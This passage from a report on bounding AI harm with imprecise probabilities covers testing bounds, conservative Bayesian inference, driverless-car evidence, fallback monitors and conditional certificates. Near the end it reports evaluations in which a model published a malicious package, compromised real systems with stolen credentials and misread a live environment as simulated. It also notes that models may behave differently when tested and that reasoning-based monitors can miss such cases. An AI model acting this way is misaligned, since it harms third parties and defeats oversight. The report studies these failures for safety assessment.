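| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The set protects against a bad prior but doesn't help when the prior is good. In mostly safe worlds, it leads to high regret. A regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse arm, so the agent worked out which arm had the higher reward and then avoided it. As a result, it never collected the evidence that the arm was safe. This is the same failure as in the guardrail, here in a problem with only two arms.

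In another test by Aryal and colleagues, the arms' success probabilities can change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average success probability of at least 0.4. Its worst case was better than that of Bayesian agents that were each certain of an extreme combination of probabilities. But as the researchers point out, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm, so the difference is due more to those agents' priors than to the use of a set.

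### When the true theory is missing

The exploding bandit, infra-Bayesian and driving tests don't show what happens when the truth is outside the set of hypotheses. In the exploding bandit, the computer drew the hidden row from the same 1,024 rows that made up the guardrail's set. The infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses included both kinds of world, and the driving planner was built on the correct assumption that each cell had a fixed crash probability. The corrupted medical images come closer to testing this, since nobody trained the classifiers on them, but those experiments measured prediction losses and had no guarantee to test.

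The toy problems are easier than real ones in other ways. An explosion ends the episode, so no harm goes unrecorded. The bandit is small enough to calculate the weights exactly, whereas a real guardrail would have to estimate them with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues worry that the agent proposing actions might learn to find loopholes in that network, but no agent in these experiments was trying to do so.

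Adding theories makes it less likely that the true one is omitted. With a million equally weighted theories, a 95 per cent guarantee needs $\alpha$ below 0.00000005. If the data separate the theories well, an $\alpha$ this small requires few extra observations, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. If they don't, every added theory that predicts harm can stay in the set and raise the bound.

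Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the true theory is missing from the list. A coin is fair, but the only two theories on the list put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. As the tosses come in, the weights keep shifting between the theories, and each repeatedly becomes almost certain. If heads stands for harm and $\alpha=0.05$, the set drops the 0.6 theory whenever tails are ahead by eight or more. The upper probability of harm is then 0.4, below the true value of 0.5. The chance of this false bound is about 24 per cent after 100 tosses and about 47 per cent after 10,000.

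## What failure-free testing can support

Certifiers rarely have a list of theories that is sure to contain the truth. They usually have a record of trials in which nothing went wrong. Suppose the hospital's robot completes $n$ independent deliveries without harming anyone. If its harm rate were $u$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-u)^n$. Setting that chance to 0.05 and solving for $u$ gives the classical 95 per cent upper limit:

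$$u=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 harmless deliveries, the limit is about 0.003. This is the number we got earlier by dropping every prior that gave the record a probability below 0.05, and it meets the coverage standard. But the limit is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so bringing it down to a threshold of $10^{-4}$ takes about 30,000 harmless deliveries, and bringing it down to one in a billion takes about 3 billion.

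Sometimes the easiest solution is to rely on a weaker claim. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how this happened at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the early 1990s. The software in its main protection system was originally required to fail on at most one demand in 10,000, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the engineers could claim higher reliability for a simpler hardware backup. Regulators accepted the weaker figure, and later tests supported it. Showing a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 with 99 per cent confidence takes 4,602 demands without a failure, whereas one in 10,000 takes about 46,000.

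Bishop and colleagues point out that such figures assume that the tester notices every failure and that the test demands are as varied as those in real use. The second assumption is false for many deployments.

### Untested conditions and missing outcomes

Suppose the hospital opens a new wing where nobody has tested the robot, and a share $g$ of future deliveries will go there. If the harm rate in the new wing could be anything, the upper limit on the overall rate is

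$$(1-g)\,u+g.$$

With $g=0.2$ and 1,000 harmless deliveries in the old wards, the limit is about 0.20. A million more deliveries there would not bring it below 0.20. To meet a threshold of 0.01 with the existing record, the hospital could send at most 0.7 per cent of deliveries to the new wing.

Economists have the same problem with missing data. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, starts from the law of total probability. Applied to harm, it is

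$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{harm}\mid\text{seen})\,P(\text{seen})+P(\text{harm}\mid\text{unseen})\,P(\text{unseen}).$$

A large enough sample reveals every term on the right except $P(\text{harm}\mid\text{unseen})$, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The width of the interval for the probability of harm therefore equals the share of unseen outcomes. Manski distinguishes this width from sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Only better data can reduce the width that comes from unseen outcomes.

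Researchers often assume that the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones. Manski thinks this is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It would be a poor assumption for the robot's logs, because a robot that has fallen down a stairwell is less likely to upload one. If 2 per cent of deliveries leave no log, the upper limit can't honestly go below 0.02.

Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" describes the choice: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." For the new wing, with $g=0.2$, the options look like this:

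| Assumption about the new wing | Upper limit on the overall harm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| At most ten times as harmful as the old wards | 0.0084 |
| No more harmful than the old wards | 0.0030 |

The middle assumption is enough for a threshold of 0.01 and is much easier to defend than the last one, so it helps to work out how strong an assumption the threshold requires before choosing an assumption.

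Researchers have long felt pressure to make stronger assumptions. Manski recounts that in 1954 the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a worst-case treatment of missing survey answers. Cochran later played the idea down because the resulting errors were too large for the approach to be useful. Manski advises accepting that the data don't support a stronger conclusion.

The hospital could also test in the new wing. If 300 deliveries there cause no harm, the limit for the wing is about 0.01 and the overall limit falls from 0.20 to 0.0044. The two separate limits both hold with at least 90 per cent confidence. These 300 tests lower the overall limit far more than a million tests outside the wing would.

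### Average harm without a maximum

The analysis so far has treated each delivery as either causing harm or not. A hospital might care more about the average amount of harm per delivery, measured in pounds of damage. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no amount of testing can establish a bound on such an average without some restriction on the possible distributions of harm.

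Suppose that after 1,000 harmless deliveries, a procedure reports that a robot causes at most $L$ pounds of harm per delivery on average. A robot that is harmless except for a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible accident on each delivery will complete 1,000 deliveries without harm about 99.9 per cent of the time. If the accident costs more than a million times $L$ pounds, the robot's true average is above $L$, so the procedure is wrong about this robot at least 99.9 per cent of the time. The same argument applies to any finite $L$.

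*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) sets out the conditions of the general theorem, which are mild. Every distribution in the collection must have a finite average, every possible average must be the average of some distribution in the collection, and every mixture of two distributions in the collection must also be in it. The notes also address quantities that can't be negative, such as harm, for which the only upper limit with guaranteed coverage is trivial.

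A known maximum solves the problem, which is why Romano and Wolf (2000) assume one. If no accident can cost more than $M$, the average cost per delivery is at most $M$ times the harm rate. After 1,000 harmless deliveries, that limit is about $0.003M$. The same record therefore gives a limit of £3,000 per delivery if the maximum is £1 million, and £3 million if it is £1 billion.

The maximum has to come from somewhere other than the tests. For a delivery robot, engineers can base it on the robot's weight, its speed and the number of people who fit in a corridor. A maximum is much harder to defend for software that can send messages and spend money.

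The theorem does not apply to a bound on the *probability* of harm, because each trial counts as 0 or 1 and so has a known maximum. But a bruise then counts as much as a death, unless the certifier bounds each kind of harm separately.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A 95 per cent limit describes how often the method errs, not the probability that this robot will harm someone on its next delivery. The hospital needs a prior to get that probability, and few engineers can defend a complete one. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, which researchers in London have developed for safety-critical software, an assessor states only the judgements they are willing to defend. All the priors that agree with those judgements form a credal set, and the analysis reports the worst result from that set.

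Bishop and colleagues start with an expert who will state only one thing, a confidence of $1-x$ that the failure rate is below $y$. The worst prior puts weight $1-x$ on a rate of $y$ and weight $x$ on a rate of 1, so the upper probability of failure is

$$(1-x)\,y+x=x+y-xy.$$

This is the contamination model again, with the expert's doubt in place of $\epsilon$. To claim a failure probability of 0.001, the expert must be 99.91 per cent sure that the rate is below 0.0001. Bishop and colleagues consider this too conservative to be useful on its own.

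A little failure-free testing greatly lowers the upper probability of failure, because a single success rules out a failure rate of 1. If an expert is 99 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.0005, the upper probability starts at 0.0105 and falls to 0.00057 after only 50 demands without a failure. However many more successes follow, it never goes below 0.0005, because the expert hasn't excluded the possibility that the rate, if below 0.0005, is almost exactly 0.0005.

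Some belief in a rate of exactly zero removes this floor. Let $P$ be the assessor's probability that the system has no faults that could cause the harm. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, prove that the worst prior then has just two points, a rate of zero with weight $P$ and some rate $q$ with weight $1-P$. After $n$ harmless trials, the probability of harm on the next one is

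$$\frac{(1-P)\,q\,(1-q)^n}{P+(1-P)(1-q)^n}.$$

If $q$ is high, the tests would almost certainly have revealed it. If $q$ is very low, it adds little risk. The worst value lies in between, close to $1/n$ when $P$ is high. For $P=0.9$ and 1,000 harmless deliveries, it is about 0.00104, which gives a probability of harm of about 0.00004. Here is how the result depends on the belief:

| Belief that the harm rate is exactly zero | Upper probability of harm on the next delivery |
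|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One in a million | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.0011 |
| 50% | 0.00028 |
| 90% | 0.00004 |
| 99% | 0.000004 |

Without some belief that the rate is zero, the set includes priors with all their weight near a rate of 1, and the bound is as uninformative as it was under all Beta priors. Even a one-in-a-million belief in zero lowers the bound to 0.010, because every prior in the set then has some weight on a rate that fits the record perfectly. The belief also makes the bound less sensitive to imperfect reporting. If 1 per cent of harms go unreported, the 90 per cent figure rises by only about a hundredth of its value, whereas the bound from the near-ignorant set stayed at 1.

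The upper probability of harm rises as the prediction covers more deliveries. With a 90 per cent belief that the robot is faultless and 1,000 harmless deliveries, the upper probability of at least one harm is 0.026 over the next 1,000 deliveries and 0.095 over the next 100,000. Over longer periods it approaches 0.10, the assessor's original doubt, because a short test can't distinguish a faultless robot from one that harms somebody every 50,000 deliveries. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities of this kind for future operation without failure.

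The worst prior has to be calculated because intuition is a poor guide to it. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against a prior that only looks cautious. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the harm rate is zero and otherwise treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A faulty robot would then have an expected harm rate of 0.5, which sounds pessimistic. But 1,000 harmless deliveries are overwhelming evidence against nearly all of those rates, so the probability of harm on the next delivery falls to about 0.0000001, roughly 1/350 of the worst-case figure.

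### Grounds for believing in a zero rate

The 90 per cent belief appears to help a great deal in the table, so it needs a good argument. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable believing in a failure rate of exactly zero than in an extremely low one. An expert might say that a program is very simple and that parts of it have been formally verified, so the designers may have got it completely right. It's harder to find evidence that a complicated program certainly has faults but will fail only once in a billion uses.

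Strigini and Povyakalo describe two arguments for such a belief. An organisation may have used the same process on a series of similar products that all turned out to be free of faults. Or its checks may be known to catch a high percentage of faults, in which case one can use that percentage and an estimate of the initial number of faults to calculate the chance that none remain. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues work on the first argument in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*.

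Both arguments depend on past products. People can know that a past product ran for a long time without a failure, but they can't be certain that it had no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest replacing the rate of zero with a very low one. This makes almost no difference for the next delivery, since a 90 per cent belief in a rate of at most one in a million also gives about 0.00004. The change matters much more over a million deliveries, because a rate of one in a million then leads to harm with probability 0.63.

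They also admit that general evidence about how well development methods work is not widely available. For now, the approach suits organisations that keep good internal records.

A machine-checked proof is a stronger reason to believe that a failure rate is zero. The proofs that certain compiled programs cannot crash would justify a high probability that their crash rate is zero, with some doubt left for errors in the model of the processor. No one has such a proof that a hospital robot will do no harm. The robot's brakes can also wear out, so its overall harm rate is above zero however good the software is. Its engineers could at most believe that the *design* has no dangerous faults, and they would have to bound the risk from worn parts separately.

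A single failure eliminates the belief that the probability of failure is zero, however strong that belief was. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage because it matches engineering practice. When a supposedly faultless product fails, engineers take it out of service, find the fault and fix it, and the fixed version is a new product that needs a new argument. That's reasonable for a reactor's protection system. For a product whose makers expect occasional accidents and change the software often, the belief has to take another form.

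### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock estimated that driverless cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. The lower end follows from the classical limit. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are at least as safe.

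Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, redo the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference. They rule out a fatality rate of exactly zero, because a tyre can fail even on a car with perfect software. The assessor instead states a probability that the car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. If that probability is 90 per cent, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, but if it is 10 per cent, it takes 476 million. The conservative method can therefore require fewer or more miles than the classical one, depending on what probability the assessor can justify before the test.

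Deaths in the record make a large difference. Zhao and colleagues consider a claim that cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, after 43 deaths. A uniform prior requires about 6.4 billion miles, and the conservative method with a 90 per cent belief requires 79 billion. Most of that gap comes from the seemingly harmless assumption that the lowest possible death rate is $10^{-15}$ per mile. Under the worst prior, a safe car would have exactly that rate, which would make 43 deaths almost impossible. Setting the lowest rate at $10^{-12}$ instead would reduce the requirement to about 45 billion miles. An assessor who can't justify one figure over the other should report both.

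The robotaxi company Waymo has logged 271 million autonomous miles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Even if nobody had died in crashes involving those cars, the 95 per cent upper limit on their death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, just above the human figure for 2013. One death would raise the limit to about 1.75. On Zhao and colleagues' assumptions, after a record without deaths, an assessor with a 90 per cent prior belief would be more than 99 per cent confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, while one who started at 10 per cent would be about 67 per cent confident.

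The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are common enough to count. Slashdot reports Waymo's claim that its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent. These figures imply about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 expected for human drivers. If we take the expected number as exact, allowing for chance puts the reduction between 79 and 85 per cent. Luck is therefore not a plausible explanation for the result.

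The expected number is harder to estimate, because Waymo chose where and when its cars drove, and the comparison needs human drivers on similar roads. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, points out that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Hughes discusses a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. Waymo itself claims a larger reduction, 95 per cent, for serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

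Soon after Kalra and Paddock's estimate, Bishop (2016) suggested something close to using crashes to draw conclusions about deaths, in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*. A claim about crashes needs only about a million miles, and seat belts and air bags will still stop most crashes from becoming fatal when a computer is driving. The argument is sensible, but it depends on an assumption about what share of crashes are fatal. If driverless cars avoid minor collisions better than they avoid the rare situations that kill people, their death rate will fall by less than their crash rate. An assessor would have to defend a limit on that difference, as with the limit on how much more harmful the hospital's new wing can be.

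### New cities and new versions

Waymo's total also combines different places, and they may not be equally safe. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out one city as an exception. Zhao and colleagues analyse how much a record from one city supports a claim about another. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, which was enough for city A with a 90 per cent prior belief. The number of further miles it needs in city B depends on how confident the assessor is that B is no more dangerous than A:

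| Confidence that B is no more dangerous | Further miles needed in B without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |
| 10% or less | No number is enough |

The same table applies if A and B are two versions of the software. Making up for a 1 per cent doubt about an update takes 19 million miles, which is a lot for a company that updates its cars regularly.

Beyond a certain point, extra clean miles in A increase the number needed in B. The worst prior assigns the assessor's doubt to a case where the car is almost perfect in A but slightly too dangerous in B. Clean miles in A are more likely in that case than in any other, so each clean mile makes the case more probable. The calculation is correct, but an assessor who finds this prior absurd should say why and exclude it, because the method uses only stated judgements.

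Companies can also limit their safety claims to a short future period. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose claims such as a 90 per cent probability that a fleet's self-driving functions cause no accident in the next year. If the year passes safely, the longer record supports a larger fleet or a longer period. For the hospital robot with a 90 per cent belief in zero, the upper probability of any harm during the next 3,000 deliveries is just under 5 per cent after 1,000 harmless ones. The hospital could then run those 3,000 and recalculate. The bound is useful for this limited period even though it would be useless for the robot's whole lifetime, but patients in the corridors bear the risk if the initial belief is wrong.

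Even a long record can be too coarse. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either lets a car carry out its plan or intervenes. In their illustration, 50,000 decisions include two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only "four failures", an assessor doesn't know how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious attempts to use such a log can produce dangerously optimistic claims. Interventions are also hard to judge. When the car brakes and nothing happens, nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. That outcome is always missing, in Manski's terms, so analysts have to reconstruct it with a simulation.

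### Language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes the next $n$ independent tasks without failure. Strigini and Povyakalo bound the same quantity for conventional software, with demands in place of tasks.

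A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) finds that testing each prompt only once overstates reliability. The paper estimates the pass rate of the worst prompt as well as the average. On JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests that a model should refuse, it estimates a 90 per cent probability that the model refuses at least one request less than 2 per cent of the time. An attacker who found such a request would get a harmful answer on almost every attempt.

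A low average failure rate can hide a prompt on which the model almost always fails. Suppose a model fails 98 per cent of the time on one prompt out of 100 and never on the others. A user who picks prompts at random gets a failure on about 1 per cent of tries, but an attacker who knows the bad prompt gets one on 98 per cent. For the attacker, the share $g$ of use that differs from the test is one, so the limit $(1-g)u+g$ is also one, however many random prompts the model has passed. The same is true if a model can recognise tests and behaves differently in them.

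The independence assumption also becomes harder to defend once models act as agents. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach* excludes agentic work because memory and tools make each task depend on earlier ones. If an early mistake can affect everything the agent does afterwards, 1,000 harmless tasks in one session may count as a single trial, in which case the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the harm rate per session is 0.95.

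## Certificates that stay informative when much is unknown

If testing leaves the upper probability of harm close to one and nobody can honestly narrow the credal set, a certifier can certify a different claim. A hospital that can't bound the harm its robot will do over ten years may still be able to bound the harm over the next two seconds, or show that the robot adds little to a danger the patients face anyway. Such claims leave most of the uncertainty in place, so they are worth making only if they are enough for the decision the hospital has to make.

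### Short horizons and a fallback

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless a verifier approves it again. The verifier then has fewer steps to analyse at a time. They also mention hardware that provably works only for a set time or in a set place, which would enforce the limit without the AI system's cooperation.

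Renewing a certificate doesn't by itself lower the total risk. Fifty certificates of 100 steps each cover the same 5,000 steps as one long certificate, so with a risk of 0.001 per step, the bound on the probability of harm is still about 0.99.

Renewal helps if the engineers learn something between periods, or if a run-time monitor detects problems early. The monitor compares incoming observations with the world model. When they stop matching, a fallback controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. Switching the system off may not be enough because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, it isn't safe to disable the controller of a moving car.

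Suppose the world departs from the model during a period with probability at most $\epsilon$. The monitor notices a departure in time with probability at least $d$, and harm follows a handover to the fallback with probability at most $f$. The probability of harm after a departure is then at most

$$h=(1-d)+d f,$$

and if the model itself gives harm a probability of $p$, the upper probability for the period is at most $(1-\epsilon)p+\epsilon h$.

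With $p=0.000001$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound without a monitor is about 0.01. With a monitor that has $d=0.99$ and $f=0.01$, it is about 0.0002, fifty times lower. This treats false alarms as harmless, though each unnecessary handover carries the fallback's own risk. The weak point is $d$, because engineers can test a monitor only on departures they have thought of. If they know nothing about how it handles the others, $d$ is zero and the monitor doesn't lower the bound.

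The fallback matters just as much. If nothing is known about it, $f$ is 1, so $h$ is 1 and even a perfect monitor can't lower it. Does the fallback then need its own certificate?

In the traditional design, called Simplex, an unverified "advanced" controller normally runs the system, and a decision module hands control to a simpler "baseline" controller when danger is near. Engineers certify the decision module and the baseline controller in advance, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes.

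In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove the need to certify the baseline controller in advance. At each step, the advanced controller proposes a command and the baseline controller extends it into a complete plan, which might end with the robot stopped. The decision module checks whether the plan would keep the system safe for ever, under every disturbance the model allows. If so, it stores the plan and carries out the first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last plan it approved.

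They prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers output, provided it starts with a safe plan and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. The proof is by induction. At the start, the stored plan is safe from the current state. Carrying out one command leaves the rest of the plan safe from the next state, and the module replaces a plan only with another safe one. In one simulation, neural networks steered 15 aircraft across a circle. Two collided when the networks had direct control, but under the new design all stayed 1,500 feet apart.

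So the fallback controller doesn't need a certificate in advance, but each fallback plan needs one before the system relies on it. The advanced controller's proposal and the fallback plan depend on the same model of the system, so the fallback plan can fail too if a gust is stronger than the model allows. If the model allows gusts of any strength, no plan for an aircraft can be certified.

Mehmood and colleagues also note that a decision module can be correct even if it rejects every plan, in which case a robot that starts parked would stay parked. They therefore prove a second theorem, which shows that the advanced controller has full control if three conditions hold: each of its commands leaves a safe plan available, the baseline controller always finds such a plan, and the decision module always accepts it.

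The self-driving car in Dalrymple and colleagues' example deals better with a faulty model. Its backup system has a separate world model with weaker assumptions about the surroundings, and a shorter list of safety requirements. This seems right, because the backup takes over when the main model may have failed. The backup's certificate has to hold over a wider credal set, and it can do so by guaranteeing less. For example, a car that only has to pull over doesn't need to predict the traffic ten minutes ahead.

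Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, expects guarantees to cover short periods at best. Ammann replies that such guarantees would still be useful (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). While the advanced controller runs, the verifier only has to look about two steps ahead and show that the fallback could still recover the system. Ammann's 2026 revision of Dalrymple's programme thesis uses the same structure, with one certificate for the main controller, monitor and backup together. The argument is convincing for systems that can reach a safe state and stay there, but weaker for actions whose effects continue after the system stops.

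### Added risk

Suppose a patient on a ward comes to harm with probability $r$ if the robot stays in its dock, and with probability $r+0.001$ if it makes its deliveries. Nobody knows how dangerous the ward is, so $r$ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. The upper probability of harm is then 0.901 if the robot makes its deliveries and 0.9 if it stays in its dock, so a gate with a threshold of 0.01 would reject both options. If $r$ could be as high as 1, the bound for staying in the dock would be vacuous.

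The added risk is $(r+0.001)-r=0.001$ for every $r$. A certificate can therefore guarantee that, under every distribution in the credal set, acting raises the probability of harm by at most 0.001 compared with not acting. This doesn't guarantee that the patient is safe, but the hospital may not need that guarantee to decide about the robot.

The verifier has to subtract the probability of harm without the robot from the probability with it before taking the worst case. If it first computes the two ranges, 0.001 to 0.901 with the robot and 0 to 0.9 without it, and then subtracts, the result runs from −0.899 to 0.901. This range allows the ward to be dangerous when the robot is working there and safe when it isn't. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, gives a similar warning about medical decisions, where the value of learning more before choosing depends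 on how the options perform jointly, which separate bounds don't capture.

Iskandar also notes that choosing the option with the best worst case can be too conservative when the credal set is broad. An alternative is *minimax regret*, which measures how far each option falls short of the best one under the same distribution, then selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If only harm counts, the robot's largest shortfall is 0.001, however dangerous the ward is.

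An even clearer example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI system that translates a program from one language to another and proves that the two versions are equivalent. If both versions behave identically on every input, the translation adds no risk from that behaviour, even if nobody knows which inputs will arrive or how much harm the original causes. They acknowledge that equivalence can be hard to define, because the two programs may have very different structures.

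The unknown part cancels only if it is the same with and without the action. If the robot instead raises the patient's existing risk $r$ by a tenth, the added risk is $0.1r$, which can be as high as 0.09. If the action's own effect is unknown, subtraction doesn't help at all. A new drug that might do anything could raise a patient's risk from 0 to 1.

The phrase "relative to doing nothing" can also mislead. Dalrymple's original example specification concerned people who are harmed when the AI controller acts but would have been unharmed had it done nothing. A small difference between the two rates of harm doesn't bound the probability of such harm, because an action can harm some people and save nearly as many others. Suppose $r$ is 0.4995, so that the probability of harm with the robot is 0.5005. These rates allow for a ward where everyone harmed with the robot would have been unharmed without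 it. Over all the permitted values of $r$, the upper probability of harm that inaction would have prevented is therefore 0.5005, although the added risk is exactly 0.001.

Nobody can settle this by collecting more rates, because no patient goes through the same day both with and without the robot. If the engineers can show that the robot never prevents a harm, the two figures are equal. Ammann's revision describes the bound as "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual", which fits either reading, so a certificate should state which one it uses.

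The baseline can also move. If each of 500 actions adds at most 0.001 to the probability of harm compared with stopping just before it, together they can add up to 0.5 compared with never starting. Stopping can also become dangerous once the system has started, as it does for a car that has joined a motorway. It seems safest to fix the baseline before the system's first action and certify the whole sequence against it.

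### Bounds that depend on an assumption

A *conditional certificate* is a guarantee that the probability of harm is at most $b$ if a named assumption $A$ holds. It doesn't include a probability for $A$, so if $A$ might be false and nobody knows what would happen then, the unconditional bound can still be 1. If somebody later shows that $A$ fails with probability at most $\epsilon$, the unconditional bound becomes $b+\epsilon$.

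Engineers often build large systems this way. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture* uses contracts in which each component guarantees something on the assumption that its neighbours meet their own guarantees. Another common assumption is that the machine in use is the one the proof describes. Dickson objects that nobody can be sure of this just by looking at a machine, and Ammann would address the problem with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

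An assumption failed in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Before releasing a model, the company has it attack fictional targets in "capture-the-flag" exercises, where it must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The model runs without the usual safeguards against misuse because the tests are meant to measure what it can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says of this practice, "That is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

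Some of the environments that Anthropic's testing partner Irregular had built were connected to the internet. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither knew about the connection. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure.

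Anthropic's later *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents and concludes that none would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. If that is right, the incidents don't refute the conditional claim. But the claim didn't protect the affected companies, because its condition was false.

The other protections also depended on the tests being isolated. Running the models without safeguards was safe only under that condition. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, which made it easier for them to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't. These protections were therefore not independent, so multiplying their failure rates would have given a false bound.

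The earliest incident took place in January 2026, but nobody noticed for months. Anthropic began its review in July, after OpenAI disclosed a break-out by its own models. The first search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

The three incidents in the first search involved six runs, or about 0.00004 of the runs reviewed. That rate would meet a threshold of $10^{-4}$, but it's a poor guide to the probability of harm once isolation has failed. Anthropic later built a simulated test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world, but the figures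 suggest that the upper probability of harm in a faulty environment is thousands of times higher than the average over all runs.

Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch this behaviour. A monitor that instead reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that relies on the agent's account of the situation can make the same mistake as the agent. A certifier could defend different values of $d$ for the two kinds of monitor.

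A useful assumption is one that somebody can check before harm occurs. Isolation can be checked this way. Anthropic lists validating every access path before the evaluation and watching the logs in real time among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. "The agent has good intentions" is much harder to check and comes close to assuming the conclusion. The assumption also has to match the intended use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. A certificate that assumes isolation would not have applied to that test.

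### Bounds at several widths

A certifier who can't decide how wide the credal set should be can report the bound for several sets, each containing the one before. For the hospital robot, the upper probability of serious harm is 0.005 under the three conditions the engineers described, 0.080 if the sensor may also have failed, and 1 if anything may happen. Each bound is correct for its own set, and comparing them shows that the robot fails a threshold of 0.01 once the certifier allows for sensor failure.

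The decision maker still has to choose a row. Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982), in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, proposed rating distributions by reliability, dropping those below a chosen level, and picking the option whose worst case across the remaining distributions is best. Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, makes the set of distributions depend on the stakes. When there is more to lose, a probability judgement must be held with more confidence to count, so the set is wider.

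Hill's example is an urn with a million balls. A regional governor knows for certain that at most 10,000 of them are red, and expert advisers estimate that at most ten are. The governor can take a bet that pays \$10,000 if a ball drawn at random is blue and loses \$1 million if it's red. A second bet multiplies both amounts by a thousand. Here are the lowest expected values of the two bets:

| Basis for the set | Highest probability of red | Small bet | Large bet |
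|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers' estimate | 0.00001 | \$9,989.90 | \$9,989,900 |
| What is known for certain | 0.01 | −\$100 | −\$100,000 |

With any single set, either both bets are worth taking or neither is. But it seems reasonable to trust the advisers with \$1 million and not with \$1 billion. Hill allows this by using the narrow set for the small bet and the wide set for the large one. The governor only has to rank the sets by confidence, not put a probability on the advisers being right.

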